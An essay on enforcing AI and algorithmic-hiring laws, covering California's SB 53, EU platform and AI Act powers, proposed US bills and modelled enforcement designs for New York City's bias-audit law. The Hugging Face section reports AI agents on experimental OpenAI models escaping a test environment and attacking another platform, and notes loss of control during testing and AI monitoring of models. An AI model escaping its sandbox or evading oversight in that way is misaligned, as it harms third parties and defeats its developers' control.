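The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, then reviewed what OpenAI published with its next models. Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reports that OpenAI assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has breached SB 53 at least three times this year.

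OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it describes as the foundation of its safety work. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices match specific legal requirements.

That reply might satisfy a court on cyberattacks, because OpenAI tested for them and gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk. It is weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. Still, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and he does not appear to have done so over the missing tiers.

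A small group found this alleged breach by comparing public documents, without a complaint from a victim or a tip from an insider. Null compliance usually prevents outsiders from detecting violations of New York City's bias audit law this way. The bigger problem here is the small penalty. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 80 minutes.

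### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and a duty to report incidents cannot help until the company knows that one has happened.

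California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

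The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit is new, and no court has decided whether these claims are true.

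Bonta turned to much older law, as the headline of AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) suggests. The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53, probably because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers may therefore have no duty to report an attack that damages computers but hurts nobody. Under nuisance law, a judge can order a company to end a danger to the public whether or not it filed the required reports.

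Many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, the evaluator METR told Congress (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Nothing in SB 53 lets a state official enter a company's premises and check how well this monitoring works. The attorney general can subpoena records when he investigates, but he has to know what to ask for, and he may need a judge's help if the company resists.

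### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Commission has much broader powers over online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union must, under the Digital Services Act, assess the risks they create, keep a public archive of their advertisements and let approved researchers study their data. The Commission can demand documents, interview staff, inspect offices and order a company to explain its algorithms.

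Each of these platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines nearly all of the platform's duties under the act and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform later publishes the audit and its response. It can remove confidential details from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text.

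This combines the private examination of banks with the public reports of New York's hiring law, and a platform cannot quietly withhold a bad audit as some New York employers did. But the platform chooses and pays its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The act limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result, audits by the same firm for more than ten years in a row, and audits by firms that sold the platform related services in the previous year. Large accountancy firms carried out most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. No one routinely repeats the auditors' measurements, so the public has little way to tell whether a good result reflects a compliant platform or a lenient auditor.

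### Twenty-six months to fine X

The first fine under the act came from the Commission's own investigation. On 12 October 2023, days after the Hamas attack on Israel, the Commission sent X a formal request for information about how it handled illegal content and disinformation. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December and widened the case to include several of X's transparency duties.

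On 12 July 2024 the Commission told X that it had provisionally found three breaches. X sold anyone the blue check mark that had once shown it had verified an account. Its advertising archive was slow and left out important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. It also put barriers in the way of researchers, including terms of service that barred them from collecting public data automatically. The Commission reached these findings before X's first yearly audit, which was not due until the following month.

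X could then read the Commission's file and reply. The Commission issued its final decision on 5 December 2025, nearly 17 months after the provisional findings and almost 26 months after the first request. It fined X €120 million and gave it 60 working days to say how it would fix the check marks, and 90 to produce a plan for the archive and researchers' access. X could face further daily penalties if it did not comply. X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026, and such appeals often take two years or more.

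The Commission had not yet decided the original questions about illegal content and disinformation. It makes sense that these would take longer, because an official can open an advertising archive and see that a field is missing, but showing that a platform does too little about disinformation takes far more evidence. Disclosure duties may be among the easier parts of a large law to enforce, provided that someone is assigned to check them.

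The same day, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to improve its own advertising archive, without fining it. A company that cooperates can avoid a penalty, as in the lower levels of an enforcement pyramid. The threat of a fine is credible partly because the maximum grows with the company's revenue. For Meta, which had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, the 6% maximum would be about $12 billion.

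Large fines also brought a political backlash. American officials condemned the decision on X as an attack on free speech and on American companies. Later that month the United States barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act. A regulator that expects such a backlash may spend more time on its evidence or bring fewer cases.

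### The AI Act's new powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for many high-risk systems, including hiring software, to December 2027, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place.

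Developers must keep technical documents for the Commission, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary is more demanding than AB 2013. For example, a large developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it collected from them. A newspaper could therefore learn that its website was a major source, but not which articles the developer used. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

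The Commission can begin by talking to a developer and then demand documents. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint outside experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue merely for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

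No fine under these powers appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Given how long the X case took, four months is far too short to judge enforcement, and the Commission could have requested documents without announcing it. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that describes how to comply. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so it will probably start with questions rather than penalties.

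### Government evaluators inside the companies

Three members of the US Congress want to put officials much closer to AI developers' work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), released by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs on 19 November, announces the outline of their SAFE AI Act. Celeste Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, said that it "brings in an outside set of eyes". The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, as California does, with civil penalties for violations. States could still pass stricter laws.

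*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft that would have government staff work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might give a company in Hugging Face's position a claim for its losses.

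The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Officials could hardly enforce the limit on capability gains using only published summaries, because a company can make rapid progress on models it has not announced.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to verify companies' claims. None of the three bills has become law.

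The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for all of them, because it came from experimental models. A rule that applies only from a model's release would have come too late. A test before internal use might also have come too late, since the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. Evaluators who worked at OpenAI every day and could read the logs might have noticed the earlier signs that California says OpenAI missed, if they had the authority to examine experiments as well as finished models.

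Other industries have had resident inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating American nuclear power plant and generally moves them after seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. AI evaluators would need similar rules, and the government would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. The pool of evaluators is small, as the later careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* show. One writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

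Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, which is longer than the 13 months OpenAI took to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. The Commerce Secretary, however, could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage. Outside auditors may arrive sooner than the Act's main provisions, because Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them. But the developers would choose their own auditors, and when companies in Gujarat did so, the regulator did not believe the resulting reports.

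## One hiring-audit law under four enforcement designs

Bank examiners, pollution inspectors and class-action lawyers enforce different laws against different companies, so their records do not show directly which design would suit a law like New York City's. To make the comparison easier, this section applies all four designs to one invented employer, using assumed numbers throughout.

The employer uses software that scores applicants, and it must publish a bias audit every year. The audit costs $20,000. Publishing it adds $10,000 a year in expected legal costs, because applicants could use a poor result in a discrimination case. Complying therefore costs $30,000 a year. If someone proves that the employer skipped the audit, it pays $150,000. An employer that considers only money will comply if it thinks the chance of punishment is above:

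$30,000 ÷ $150,000 = 20%

| Design | Starting assumptions | Expected yearly cost of skipping the audit | One change | New expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 0.25% chance of a penalty | $375 | Somebody always notices the violation | $3,750 |
| Random inspection | Agency inspects 10% of employers a year | $15,000 | Agency inspects 25% | $37,500 |
| Private lawsuits | 5,000 applicants, $500 each, 2% chance of losing | $50,000 | 500 applicants | $5,000 |
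| Whistleblower award | Insider could earn $45,000 but has a 30% chance of losing her job | $0 | Chance of losing her job falls to 20% | $75,000 |
| Enforcement pyramid | Agency inspects 10% a year and only warns at first | $0 until the first warning | Agency inspects 25% | $0 until the first warning |

### What each result depends on

The 0.25% for complaints comes from the earlier four-step example, which assumes a 10% chance that anyone notices the violation. If someone always noticed, the expected penalty would be ten times higher but still only an eighth of the cost of complying. Only a quarter of complaints lead to a penalty, so the employer would have a reason to buy the audit only if that person were also more than 80% likely to complain.

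The inspection figures assume that an inspector who visits a violator always proves the violation. If officials succeed only 60% of the time, inspecting a quarter of employers gives:

25% × 60% × $150,000 = $22,500

The agency would then have to inspect a third of all employers every year to reach the 20% threshold. Training its inspectors may be cheaper than hiring enough new ones to do that.

Private lawsuits deter the large employer because damages grow with the number of applicants. It could owe $2.5 million, so a 2% chance of losing means an expected cost of $50,000. An employer with a tenth as many applicants faces a tenth of that cost and will skip the audit. The large employer will skip it too if its chance of losing falls below 1.2%, which an arbitration clause could easily cause. A cautious employer might still comply at those odds, because a $2.5 million judgment could ruin it.

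For the whistleblower award, suppose the insider is a recruiter who earns $80,000 a year. If she reports her employer, she has a 30% chance of losing her job and a year's pay, so her expected loss is $24,000. The award is 30% of the $150,000 penalty, or $45,000, but her report has only a 50% chance of leading to a penalty. Her expected award is therefore $22,500, which is less than her expected loss, so she stays silent. If legal protection cuts her chance of losing her job to 20%, her expected loss falls to $16,000 and she reports. The employer then faces a 50% chance of the penalty.

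Real people do not switch this sharply, since some recruiters would report without a reward and others would never inform on a colleague. But where many insiders are undecided about reporting, slightly better protection for them could greatly increase an employer's risk.

An agency that inspects 10% of employers a year has this chance of reaching a particular violator within five years:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

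Inspecting 25% of employers a year raises the figure to 76%. But if the first visit brings only a warning, a calculating employer loses nothing by waiting for it. At the 10% rate, it would save $30,000 a year for ten years on average, then start complying when the warning arrived. A warning can work well if the agency follows it up. With a 50% chance of a second inspection the next year and a $150,000 fine, skipping the audit again would bring an expected $75,000 in fines to save $30,000.

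If most violators do not know about the law, the agency could send the warning to every employer at once instead of waiting for an inspector to reach them.

### A public register of audits

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would post them all on one public site. Employers would have to register a compliant audit before using a tool and to keep old audits available. The federal government already has a similar register, the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, for audits of organisations that spend federal grants.

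Each audit would be in a machine-readable format and give the tool's version number, the date the employer first used it and the period the data came from. Readers need these details. Without a version number, for example, they cannot tell whether an impact ratio changed because the software changed. In 62% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool was for. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's.

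The researchers also want auditors to report results for applicants whose race or sex is unknown. In the earlier example, software selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, and another 20 applicants had no recorded sex. The women's impact ratio could be anything from 0.67 to 1.0. If the auditor also reports that the software selected eight of those 20, the women's selection rate must be between 40 ÷ 112 and 48 ÷ 108. With the men's rate still at 50%, the ratio's range narrows to 0.71 to 0.89.

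A register also lets an agency target its inspections better. Suppose the city has 1,000 employers and can inspect 100 of them a year. If 600 have registered audits, the agency can choose all 100 from the other 400. This raises their chance of inspection from 10% to 25%, which is enough to make skipping the audit more expensive on average than doing it.

This works only after at least half the employers have registered. If only 200 have, the other 800 face a 12.5% chance of inspection and will keep waiting. A large round of inspections in the first year might push registration past half, after which the usual 100 would be enough. The agency would still have to check some registered audits, or employers would learn to register worthless ones.

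### A signed statement from every employer

The register does not show which of the 400 remaining employers are breaking the law, because many may not use covered software. This problem is called null compliance. The city could solve much of it by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short yearly statement, signed by an executive, saying whether it uses a covered tool.

Suppose that 300 of the 400 say they use no covered tool, 40 admit to using one without an audit and 60 file nothing. Officials can now identify 100 violations without inspecting anyone, since failing to file would itself be an offence. The other 300 employers have each made a factual claim that could be false, whereas before, an outsider who found no audit on their websites had no claim to check.

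The agency can then inspect 100 of the 300 at random. If 20 of their statements are false, it can estimate that about 60 of all 300 statements are false, with a margin of error of roughly 20. New York City has never had such an estimate. Each of the 300 also faces a one-in-three chance of inspection, which makes the expected penalty $50,000.

If the statement asked only whether an employer uses an "automated employment decision tool", the employer could read the definition narrowly and answer no, and it would be hard to prove that it lied. A better version would ask which products score or rank applicants, for which jobs, and how much weight managers give the results. A recruiter would know whether those answers were true, so insiders would also have something definite to report. The law would need a separate penalty for false answers, heavy enough that lying costs more than admitting to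 a missing audit.

Employers with no hiring software would have to fill in a form too. This is a burden, though a small one if the form is short, and any employers who hadn't heard of the law would learn about it from the form.

New York State's legislature has passed a bill with a similar requirement. Public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report each year on their use of AI, human oversight of their systems, and jobs lost or created, according to the State Senate press release *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it.

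The state's Department of Labor would publish the results by industry, region and business size, so an applicant could not look up a particular employer. The reports could still help the city if the state shared them, but they could replace the signed statement only if they included a specific question about hiring scores.

### Duties on vendors

Vendors know which customers have switched on scoring. The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected involved only 22 vendors. An agency could ask a few dozen vendors for confidential lists of their New York customers and compare them with the employers' statements. A mismatch would give the agency a good reason to ask the employer how much weight it gives the scores, but it would not prove a violation, because an employer may pay for a feature and ignore it.

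The law could also require vendors to give auditors the data they need, whatever their contracts with employers say. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own tests on a system through a remote connection, without seeing the vendor's proprietary model. These tests would expose problems that might not appear in a spreadsheet of past results.

At present an employer can post an audit that contains little or no data from its own hiring. Dividing the work between vendors and employers would make sense. A vendor could test the tool once for all its customers, and each employer could report its own cut-off score and selection rates. The audit would then cover both the software and how each employer used it, and small employers would pay less.

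The city may struggle to enforce duties on vendors in other states. It could instead bar local employers from using a tool unless its vendor has agreed to supply the information. Vendors that wanted New York customers would then have to cooperate. Some might leave the market instead, much as Google and Sony kept products out of Illinois.

### Protection for candid audits

A third of the hypothetical employer's compliance cost comes from the risk that its own audit will help someone sue it. If the law removed that risk, complying would cost $20,000, and the break-even chance of punishment would fall from 20% to about 13%. An agency that could inspect only 15% of employers a year would then have enough inspectors to make compliance worthwhile.

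But applicants would lose evidence of discrimination, which audits are partly meant to provide. A narrower safe harbour, like the one *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, could lower an employer's legal risk by reducing its penalties for problems it disclosed and fixed, while still letting applicants sue over jobs they were denied.

### How one design changes another

Lawsuits and inspections can do much more together than separately. Suppose applicants cannot sue until the agency has found a violation, but then have a 40% chance of winning $2.5 million. An employer with a 10% chance of inspection faces an expected cost of:

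10% × ($150,000 + 40% × $2.5 million) = $115,000

The same inspections without the lawsuits gave only $15,000. Lawsuits that follow the agency in this way raise the cost of being caught but don't catch more violators. Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, reports that scholars disagree about how common such lawsuits are. Some think private plaintiffs mostly reuse the work of agencies such as the SEC, but others found that the overwhelming majority of private antitrust cases from 1973 to 1983 began independently.

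The threat of lawsuits can also make a pyramid less effective. An employer that might admit a mistake to a friendly inspector will say as little as possible if the admission could cost it $2.5 million. Stephenson similarly warns that companies may refuse to help regulators write detailed standards because plaintiffs could later use those standards against them. Giving an employer 60 days to correct a first violation before anyone can sue would preserve some of the pyramid's advantage, but employers would again be tempted to wait for a warning before complying.

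Whistleblower awards fit badly with escalating penalties because a whistleblower who is due 30% of the penalty gets nothing when the agency only issues a warning. An agency that wants both could pay a fixed sum for tips about first offences, or skip the warning when an employer has lied in its signed statement.

Lawsuits can even reduce the number of audits, depending on what people can sue over. In the example, applicants sue over a missing audit, which makes skipping it more expensive. If the law also made it easier to sue over a poor result, publishing would become more expensive too. If that raised the employer's legal exposure from $10,000 to $35,000 a year, complying would cost $55,000, more than the $50,000 expected cost of being sued over a missing audit. The employer would then hide its results and risk a lawsuit.

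### Who should control private lawsuits

Legislatures usually settle these details when they write a law, before anyone knows how employers and lawyers will respond. Stephenson argues that Congress should often let the responsible agency create, limit or end private rights to sue instead. The agency knows more about where violations go undetected and whether lawsuits are interfering with its work. It can also change a rule more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

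Stephenson points out that some agencies have welcomed private suits. The SEC, for example, largely left investors to enforce its rules on contested shareholder votes while it concentrated on matters like insider trading. The head of an agency may also want private suits because they reveal which violations the staff are missing. Companies also gain less by lobbying to cut an agency's budget if private plaintiffs will enforce the law anyway.

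The danger is that an agency opposed to enforcing a law could end private lawsuits as well as its own cases. Sant'Ambrogio (2018) warns in *Private Enforcement in Administrative Courts* that presidents increasingly use their control over public enforcement to roll back laws they cannot repeal. Private enforcement is most valuable when this happens. The federal retreat from disparate impact has strengthened this objection, since Mobley's suit against Workday continued only because the president's order did not bind private plaintiffs.

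Stephenson's partial answer is to choose the default carefully. If legislators think an agency will be too reluctant to allow lawsuits, they can allow them from the start and require the agency to complete a formal rulemaking to restrict them. The agency would have to invite public comments and defend its reasons in court. This would slow a hostile administration but might not stop one, since the CFPB completed a similar process in about five months. Legislators can also create some rights to sue that the agency has no power to restrict. When Stephenson wrote, he knew of no legislature that had tried his proposal.

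New York City's current leaders want more private lawsuits. *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act Allowing New Yorkers to Sue* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announces a bill that would let workers, consumers, small businesses and non-profits sue companies themselves. Levine, the head of DCWP, said a broad right to sue was urgent because the federal government was retreating from protecting workers. WilmerHale listed the bill as pending in mid-November.

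The mayor's examples concern landlords, taxi loans and for-profit schools, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a missing bias audit. *NYC Power Act May Spur Algorithmic Pricing And Other Suits*, written by Skadden lawyers for Law360, describes a right to sue over "unlawful" practices as well as unfair, deceptive and abusive ones, which might be broad enough. The lawyers consider it uncertain whether the bill will become law. Non-profits could sue on behalf of the public, which would work well for hiring software because a civil rights group can compare hundreds of employers' websites, while an applicant sees only those of the few employers that rejected her.

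For the hiring-audit law, the City Council could start with a narrow right to sue employers that file no signed statement or admit to using a tool without an audit. Plaintiffs could prove either violation from public records, so weak cases would be rare. DCWP could later extend the right to cover false statements if it found many of them, or exclude trivial defects such as a missing date if lawyers began to sue mostly over those.
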